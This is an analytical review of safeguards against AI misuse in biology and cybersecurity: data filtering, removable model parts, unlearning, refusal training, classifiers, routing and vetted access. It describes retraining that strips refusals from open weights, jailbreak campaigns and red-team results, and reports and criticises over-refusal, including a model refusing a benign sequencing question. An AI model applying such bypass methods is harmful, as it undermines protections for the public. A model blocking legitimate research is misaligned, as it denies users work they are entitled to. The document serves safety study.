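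Open models have also become more capable. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was approaching the performance of the best US models by July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use.

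### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b (116.8 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b, in the same month as GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, especially text on hazardous biology, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then used deliberative alignment, as it had with o3, to train the models to refuse. The larger model gave safe replies to between 97.9% and 99.3% of known jailbreak prompts, depending on the subject, about as often as o4-mini.

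Those scores are for the model as OpenAI released it, but an attacker may use a modified version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b before the release to find out how dangerous it could become. In one version, the researchers only removed the model's refusals. In others, they also tried to raise its ability in biology or cybersecurity as far as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

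Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The refusals had hidden how well the model could do on one set of long questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it always declined to answer, but after retraining it scored above the experts' approximate baseline of 20%.

OpenAI compared the retrained biology model with o3 and three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one of the others already came close to gpt-oss.

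Retraining for cybersecurity achieved much less, partly because the original model had never refused on these tests. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

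### What those conclusions depend on

The first conclusion rests largely on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, though close to that threshold. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, so o3's rating depended heavily on that one test.

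METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can see that the retrained model mostly scored below o3 but not how far either model was from the High threshold. By agreement, METR assessed only the method, not whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

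The second conclusion is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already download. The comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models. My main doubt is about every developer using this standard. If five successive releases each scored two points higher than the last, each increase would look small, but the fifth release would be ten points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues make the same objection and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

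Wallace and colleagues also report a discouraging result about data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. Once the researchers had removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, as they did on general tests. This may mean that this kind of filtering achieves little or, as the researchers suggest, that an attacker who put the missing text back might not gain much. However, the comparison covers only two models, and halving a dataset can still leave many documents on every topic in it, so a much more thorough removal could have a different effect.

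### Deep Ignorance: leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried that on models they trained from scratch. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first posted the paper in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out.

Deep Ignorance uses a filter with two stages. The first searches each document for key terms, which a language model drew from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's set of material to unlearn. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it rates as likely to be hazardous. It should remove a paper on building a pathogen but keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs. Because the simple word search clears most of the text, the whole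 pipeline used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the two filtered models, they used only the word list in the main stage of pretraining and dropped every document it flagged, 8.4% of the total. The two filtered models differed in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text, where the strong filter again dropped everything flagged (9.4%) and the weak filter used the classifier to keep some of it, removing 5.0%.

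The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they had to complete an answer without seeing the four options. They still beat guessing somewhat in the multiple-choice format, where circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a method applied after pretraining that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

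When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the kind of biology papers they had removed, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models protected after pretraining. Some further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. So a company adapting an open model for a harmless purpose could accidentally remove a post-training safeguard, but it wouldn't teach a filtered model virology in the process.

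O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a lot, because anyone able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding good material to be harder. Their own attack used thousands of relevant papers that somebody had already collected, and those papers were a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons research. Collecting actual weapons research might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model gains from it, so this argument for filtering is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

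### When the user brings the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. This matters more for models that can search the web, since filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to use what it reads.

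Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the answer in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked once the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien has since written that he worries companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". In his view, a lasting solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts.

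Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this happens with tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. A laboratory technique requires precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data.

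### Anthropic's filter, and a finer one

Anthropic's published result was much more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

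$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Scores on code, prose and general knowledge didn't drop significantly. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about a stronger one. The researchers left retraining to future work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best of the classifiers on Chen and colleagues' test documents. Running it over all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a small trained classifier had flagged. With this check, filtering slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. The test documents were synthetic and may differ from real web pages in ways that matter. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is easier to teach by example than to define in a written instruction.

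Removing whole documents from training data is imprecise, because a harmless article can contain one risky paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of real hazards.

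After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After filtering of whole documents, it matched one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both gaps widened with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in other sciences and the humanities held up, apart from a slight drop in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

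A factor of 7,000 sounds conclusive, but large training runs have a lot of computing to lose. Take a run of $10^{26}$ operations. Divided by 7,000, it leaves the equivalent of $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations spent on learning the forbidden subject the ordinary way. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model took

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

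operations, and it got half of WMDP's biology questions right. The comparison is rough. It mixes medicine with biology, and the factor would probably be larger in a larger run. Still, a huge model could be very backward in a subject for its size and know a fair amount about it.

Filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning in resisting retraining in Rathi and Radford's study than in *Deep Ignorance*. Restoring a 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The two studies used different unlearning methods and different measures of recovery, so I wouldn't rely much on any single multiple.

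### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The paper's alternative to filtering is to let the model read everything but control where it stores what it learns. This builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tested the method by confining virology to part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model.

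Selective gradient masking, the newer version, reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject before training starts. The training then depends on the label of each text:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights, because the procedure sets the gradient for all the others to zero.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
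- Text with no clear label changes any of the weights, as in ordinary training.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The third rule makes the method tolerant of labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have learned the unwanted subject, an unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those same weights, so what it adds is deleted with them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but after deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the amount missed.

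They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at biology than a model trained without any biology articles, and worse even than one trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. It was better at those three related subjects than the model trained without them. It also lost a little general ability, equivalent to training with about 5% or 6% less compute.

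When the researchers retrained the models on biology, RMU's protection was gone after 50 steps. Selective masking and the stricter filter both lasted 350 steps, and the weaker filter lasted 325. Selective masking therefore resisted retraining no better than the stricter filter, and its advantages over filtering are the knowledge it keeps and the way it handles bad labels. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, since the models were tiny and removing biology from an encyclopaedia is very different from removing weapons knowledge.

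Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM, at a larger scale, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, on an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the removal resisted retraining about as well. With an unlearning method tested for comparison, retraining restored the knowledge almost completely. When the researchers hid half the labels, GRAM removed more of the knowledge than filtering did.

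As with token filtering, the gap between models with and without the subject, measured in compute, widened as the models got larger. But the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. The tests measured how well the models predict text and didn't measure what they can help someone do. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

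*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) applies selective masking to models that already have the hazardous knowledge. It works on mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss, a common design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. New hazardous knowledge goes only into certain removable experts. Meanwhile, the original experts train on general text without the removable ones, which is meant to let the old copy of the knowledge decay. Developers would not have to train a new model from scratch, but, as with unlearning, it is hard to tell whether the faded knowledge is really gone.

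### Never learning, erasing and declining

| | Never learning (filtering) | Removable parts | Learning, then erasing | Learning, then declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must decide | Before pretraining | Subjects before pretraining, deletion after | After pretraining | After pretraining, with later revisions |
| Main cost | Sorting the data, and losing harmless text | About 5–6% more computing in one test | Damage to neighbouring subjects | Over-refusals |
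| Serving a vetted expert | Needs a second model | Leave the part in | Serve the original model | Lift the refusal |
| After hostile retraining | Recovers slowly | Recovers slowly | Usually recovers fast | Refusals disappear |

The most awkward part of filtering is that developers must choose what to remove before pretraining, when they don't yet know how capable the model will be. Sorting the text takes little compute, but a developer who later finds that the filter missed something, or removed something important, has to train the model again. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time. A developer can change a refusal policy whenever it retrains the model's behaviour. This is a large advantage for a company that keeps its weights, but it doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

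Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups can't afford this kind of research. The large companies can, she said, but they are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, so outsiders don't know how much filtering they do.

For models that people can download, I think the evidence favours deciding early what the model will know. Of the approaches covered here, only filtering the training data and building the model with removable parts force an attacker to supply the missing knowledge, which they may not have. This protection is most useful for specialised facts, and much less useful for facts that a search would turn up.

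Filtering doesn't rule out refusals either, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't recognise requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. It probably learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognising harm. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer could teach them to refuse the whole subject but would struggle to allow some parts of it.

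The dual-use problem still limits data filtering and removable model parts, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic says some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

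## GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5: trained refusals with other safeguards around them

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't easily judge how much the trained refusals contribute, because the model also has classifiers and account checks around it. In October 2026, OpenAI let an outside group test one of its models with some of the safeguards switched off.

### One model with different safeguards

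SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's current flagship model, which came out on 17 November. SecureBio tested several variants built on the same saved version of the model. One variant had its biology classifiers switched off, leaving only its trained behaviour to prevent users from getting the information. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI has not released, had neither the classifiers nor the trained safeguards for biology. Other variants had all the production safeguards.

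One of the tests asked the model, working as an agent, to carry out a hazardous biology task. The refusal rates were as follows.

| Variant | Trained safeguards | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | off | off | 0% |
| First version without classifiers | on | off | 2.1% |
| Updated version without classifiers | on | off | 100% |
| Production (three configurations) | on | on | 100% |

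The 2.1% was unexpected because earlier pre-release models from OpenAI, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test even without classifiers. GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none but could still do the task. With all biology safeguards off, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied updated variants, and the one without classifiers refused every request.

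The variants' knowledge of virology barely differed. The four GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The behaviour of this frontier model thus shows the same separation between refusals and hazardous knowledge that Du and colleagues found between refusals and stored facts inside small models.

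The virology scores leave out questions that a model refused. They therefore measure what the model knows, and a user of the released product may get much less. If a model answers 61% of the questions it attempts correctly but refuses a share $r$ of them, the user gets correct answers to a share

$$0.61 \times (1 - r)$$

At a refusal rate of 90%, this would be about 6%, well below the experts. The correction can also distort comparisons between variants, because a model that refuses mainly the hardest questions will look more knowledgeable than it is.

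The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because two variants that behave so differently must differ in more than their classifiers, either in further training or in the instructions that OpenAI gives the model. SecureBio's result also covers only one task, and OpenAI knew which test the model had failed when it prepared the update. A fix aimed at that kind of request could bring the model to 100% on the test and still leave gaps elsewhere.

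The 2.1% refusal rate doesn't include cases where the model replaced the hazardous material in a request with something harmless and then went on helping. This looks like an attempt at a safe completion. SecureBio accepts that the substitution can reduce the direct risk, but points out that the help could still apply to hazardous material. A user who knows what the model swapped out may be able to swap it back.

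If the model had never learned how to do the task, the lapse in its refusals wouldn't have mattered much. This supports data filtering more than unlearning, because later training can reverse unlearning too. O'Brien and colleagues found that a little further training on harmless text undid circuit breaking, and a frontier model goes through a great deal of further training between versions. A developer that relied on unlearning would have to test after every update whether the knowledge had returned, just as OpenAI has to test whether the model still refuses.

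### Why the lapse mattered when production blocked everything

OpenAI's classifiers blocked every request to the production variants. Someone who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong with GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the underlying model would almost never have refused.

SecureBio gives two reasons to care about the trained refusals anyway. Someone might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. The value of a second safeguard depends on how often it works when the first one fails:

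$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{classifiers miss it}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{classifiers miss it})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers miss 2% of harmful requests. If the model complies with 97.9% of harmful requests, almost 2% still succeed, so its training contributes practically nothing. If it complies with 5%, only 0.1% succeed, provided that the requests the classifiers miss are no more likely than others to get past the model. If the same disguise works on both, the model could comply with nearly all the requests the classifiers miss, and its training would again add very little.

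OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

The classifiers work in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policy and can block the reply. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text the user sees until a separate check has cleared or blocked it. This monitoring applies the finding that models often represent a request as harmful even when they don't refuse it.

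OpenAI may also apply stricter treatment to accounts that repeatedly ask for restricted help, or remove their access. In biology, it worries less about a single harmful reply than about persistent probing, because it expects that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps. Refusals, blocks and bans are therefore meant to make the attacker's whole project slow and unreliable. This approach to persistent users is reasonable, but it depends on a hypothesis about how attackers work. It also protects less as models improve, if one good reply can provide the help that used to take ten.

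SecureBio's BioTIER is a broader test of how well the whole arrangement distinguishes good requests from bad ones, using harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models, which combined trained and system-level safeguards, refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of the safe ones.

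GPT-6 Astra still gave an answer of some kind to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, although its trained refusals were perfect on the single hazardous task. Not all of those answers were necessarily dangerous, as SecureBio noted about the earlier model. The safeguards had become more accurate but also stricter, and the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from about 1% to almost 5%.

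### How much refusals vary between versions

OpenAI's tests show similar changes. The table gives results for three successive models, tested without the surrounding safeguards. The first three rows cover biology requests from several sources, including real use, and the last two cover jailbreaks.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
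| Safe replies to dual-use biology requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks resisted | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, over-refusal in biology fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while replies to dangerous requests got slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its over-refusal rate was twice as high, at 2.2%. The developer seems to be trading safety against over-refusal, and occasionally improving the trade-off.

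OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, presents the rise from 59% to 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks as evidence that the company had strengthened the model itself. This mattered more than usual because Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

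The improvement is real, but the comparison exaggerates it. OpenAI produced the jailbreaks with attacker models that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. The result doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to nine out of ten biology jailbreaks in ordinary use. Because Astra might have learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training.

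A resistance of 91.5% is also less comfortable than it sounds when a user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, Astra would withstand ten attempts in a row with probability

$$0.915^{10} \approx 0.41$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59% per attempt, would withstand ten independent attempts with a probability of about 0.005. Astra would do so about eighty times as often, but would still fail more often than not. To withstand all ten 95% of the time, a model would have to resist each one with a probability of about 99.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and a model that resists one version of a request may resist them all. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which attackers adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test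 too.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed eleven weeks later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the system card that OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance fall. He credits the company with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. The fall may or may not have the same cause as the missing refusals that SecureBio found.

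The resistance that OpenAI had worked hard to train into one version did not fully carry over to the next. One plausible reason is that other training can weaken trained refusals. Rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks also rewards it for not stopping, so refusals may not survive unless training continues to include enough cases that call for them. Moving the refusal boundary is a quick fix, but it probably leads to more over-refusals.

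### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about the classifiers around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that begins with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, for example, the list has to separate dangerous material from ordinary chemistry. A language model then writes large numbers of example prompts and replies for each category. The researchers translate and rephrase these, including in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the resulting examples.

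The input classifier checks what the user sends. The output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it and estimates at each token whether the full reply will be harmful, so the system can stop it partway through. When a new kind of attack appears or the policy on a subject changes, the developer can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

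This is a positive specification in much the same sense as refusal training. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, as they do in Mu and colleagues' safety ratings.

In an automatic test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the generated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In other words, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked:

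$$1 - \frac{4.4}{86} \approx 0.95$$

The refusal rate on ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Running the system took 23.7% more computing, a substantial expense for a company that serves millions of people.

Human attackers had also tested an earlier prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened the looser, more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

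A second generation of classifiers needs less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more compute. The first classifier uses the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. OpenAI has a similar design. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also judge each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because the older output classifier could miss a reply that looked harmless on its own. This partly addresses the problem Glukhov and colleagues raised with judging replies separately, though only within one conversation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

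An average over all traffic can hide a high rate of mistaken refusals for a small group of users. If one conversation in 200 were about biology and all the mistaken refusals fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 10% of biology conversations ended in a refusal. These numbers are invented, but biologists do complain about mistaken refusals.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of several models with a question about preparing clinical samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the others answered. According to the refusal message, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable than its predecessors, and these could sometimes flag work close to biology research. A molecular biologist graded the answers, giving the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both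 85% and Claude Opus 5 75%.

This was one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. The author also found the safeguards erratic. In the same week, an Opus model refused basic questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In the first case, the mistaken block left the researcher unable to use the model, and it may have prevented little harm, because anyone with bad intentions could have asked an open model.

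### Sending a request to a weaker model

Anthropic tried a softer response with Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use in June 2026. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead of letting Fable answer them. Fable belongs to the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations two months before Fable's release because it could break into computers.

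OpenAI has a related option in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, that lets users choose to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The company made its cybersecurity safeguards much stricter when it released GPT-5.6 in July, and they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this would get in the way of harmless users, which is why OpenAI offers the retry.

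Unlike refusals and safe completions, which limit what a reply contains, routing has an older, weaker model write the reply. The user gets a complete answer, but one no better than what the public could already get from that model. This makes sense if the danger lies in the newest abilities, but less so for a dangerous fact that both models know, because protection then depends on how well the weaker model's own refusals work.

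A mistake also costs the user less. Someone whose harmless question goes to a weaker model usually still gets a usable answer, so the developer can afford to be suspicious more often. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a harmless request and $H$ the harm avoided by acting on a dangerous one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the request is dangerous satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

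Suppose that refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and refusing a dangerous one prevents 100. The developer should then refuse any request that has more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If routing a harmless request to the weaker model does only a fifth as much harm as refusing it, the threshold for routing falls to about 0.2%, assuming that routing a dangerous request prevents as much harm as refusing it. Routing would probably prevent somewhat less, which would push the threshold back up.

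Routing resembles Li and colleagues' proposal to serve an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, except that the choice of model depends on the content of the request rather than the customer's identity. A programmer who never touches a sensitive subject therefore always gets the full model. The developer doesn't have to erase any knowledge, because the older or smaller model that handles sensitive requests already lacks the abilities in question. The weak point is the classifier that sorts the requests. If a user can make a dangerous request look like an ordinary one, it goes to the strongest model, whose trained refusals are again the last safeguard.

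### How long it takes experts to get through

The percentage of attacks a safeguard blocks depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose. Another measure is how long skilled people need to defeat the safeguard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in the other.

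The institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find, someone without that skill may give up, and a company that monitors its accounts has more time to notice the attempt. A well-funded group that could hire such an expert would hardly be delayed.

Companies now put large resources into finding these weaknesses first. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one of its reference processors for about 80 years. For GPT-6 Astra, it also hired four private organisations to attack the model together with its safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require that the attack obtain forbidden help and that the model remain capable while giving it. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks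 that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

Internal testers could read the model's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies, and the outside organisations could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. An ordinary user sees none of this, so the hours testers spent probably understate how long an attacker would need. But their testing ended after a set period, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. One person who publishes a method can also save everyone else the work of finding it. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type. It continues testing after release and fixes what people report, which it can do only because the model runs on its own servers.

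The expert results therefore support the limited claim that classifiers and better refusal training have made misusing some models far more work. No tester has shown that a determined expert can't extract the knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this while the knowledge remains in the weights.

### Lifting a refusal for vetted users

Because the knowledge stays in the model, OpenAI can relax the safeguards for people it has checked, and it increasingly does so.

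Daybreak Blue is a form of access to OpenAI's models for organisations and individuals who defend computer systems. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares results under this access and standard access. One set of tasks asks the model to prove that a flaw in a program is exploitable, which defenders do to decide what to repair first and attackers do to break into systems. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised simulated attacks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

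Both figures in each pair come from the same model, so the model had nearly all the ability even when the safeguards blocked it. But on a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI can allow requests in one part of a subject and still block the rest, separating them much more finely than RMU did in virology.

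OpenAI offers a separate series of models for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented the first in April as a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure systems. OpenAI extended the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. A subscription alone doesn't give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

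Researchers who prefer the general models can apply to a different programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research. It lets vetted organisations get some dual-use answers that OpenAI withholds from the public. Monitoring continues, and the most dangerous categories stay blocked for everyone.

OpenAI justifies these programmes in terms of who should have the abilities. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for selected developers and US government partners in May. It argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage those defenders" who work to prevent and detect biological threats. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for cybersecurity, describing a brief "defender's window" in which people who protect systems can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. In the system card, OpenAI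 adds that verified institutions let it support advanced science without relying only on broad restrictions.

These are reasons for giving some people more access than others, not arguments against unlearning. The connection to unlearning is an inference from how the programmes work. OpenAI can quickly lift a restriction for a virologist because the virology is still in the model. If the company had erased that knowledge, approval would change nothing until the company retrained the model or served a different one. A developer that expects to sell these abilities to vetted customers therefore has a practical reason to withhold knowledge instead of deleting it, whether or not that reason influenced the decision.

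GPT-Rosalind weakens the inference. OpenAI already maintains this separate biology model for vetted users, and published a system card for a newer version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October. It could in principle erase hazardous biology from its public models and leave it in the specialist one, without the expense of an additional model.

A company that used erasure instead of refusals would lose the ability to set different limits for different users. GPT-6 Astra has a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, a standard one for most people, and looser ones for different groups of vetted users. An account can move between them as OpenAI learns more about it. With erasure, each level would need its own model. Models with removable parts, such as those that Roland and colleagues built, would come closer to this flexibility, but the developer could only switch whole subjects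 on or off.

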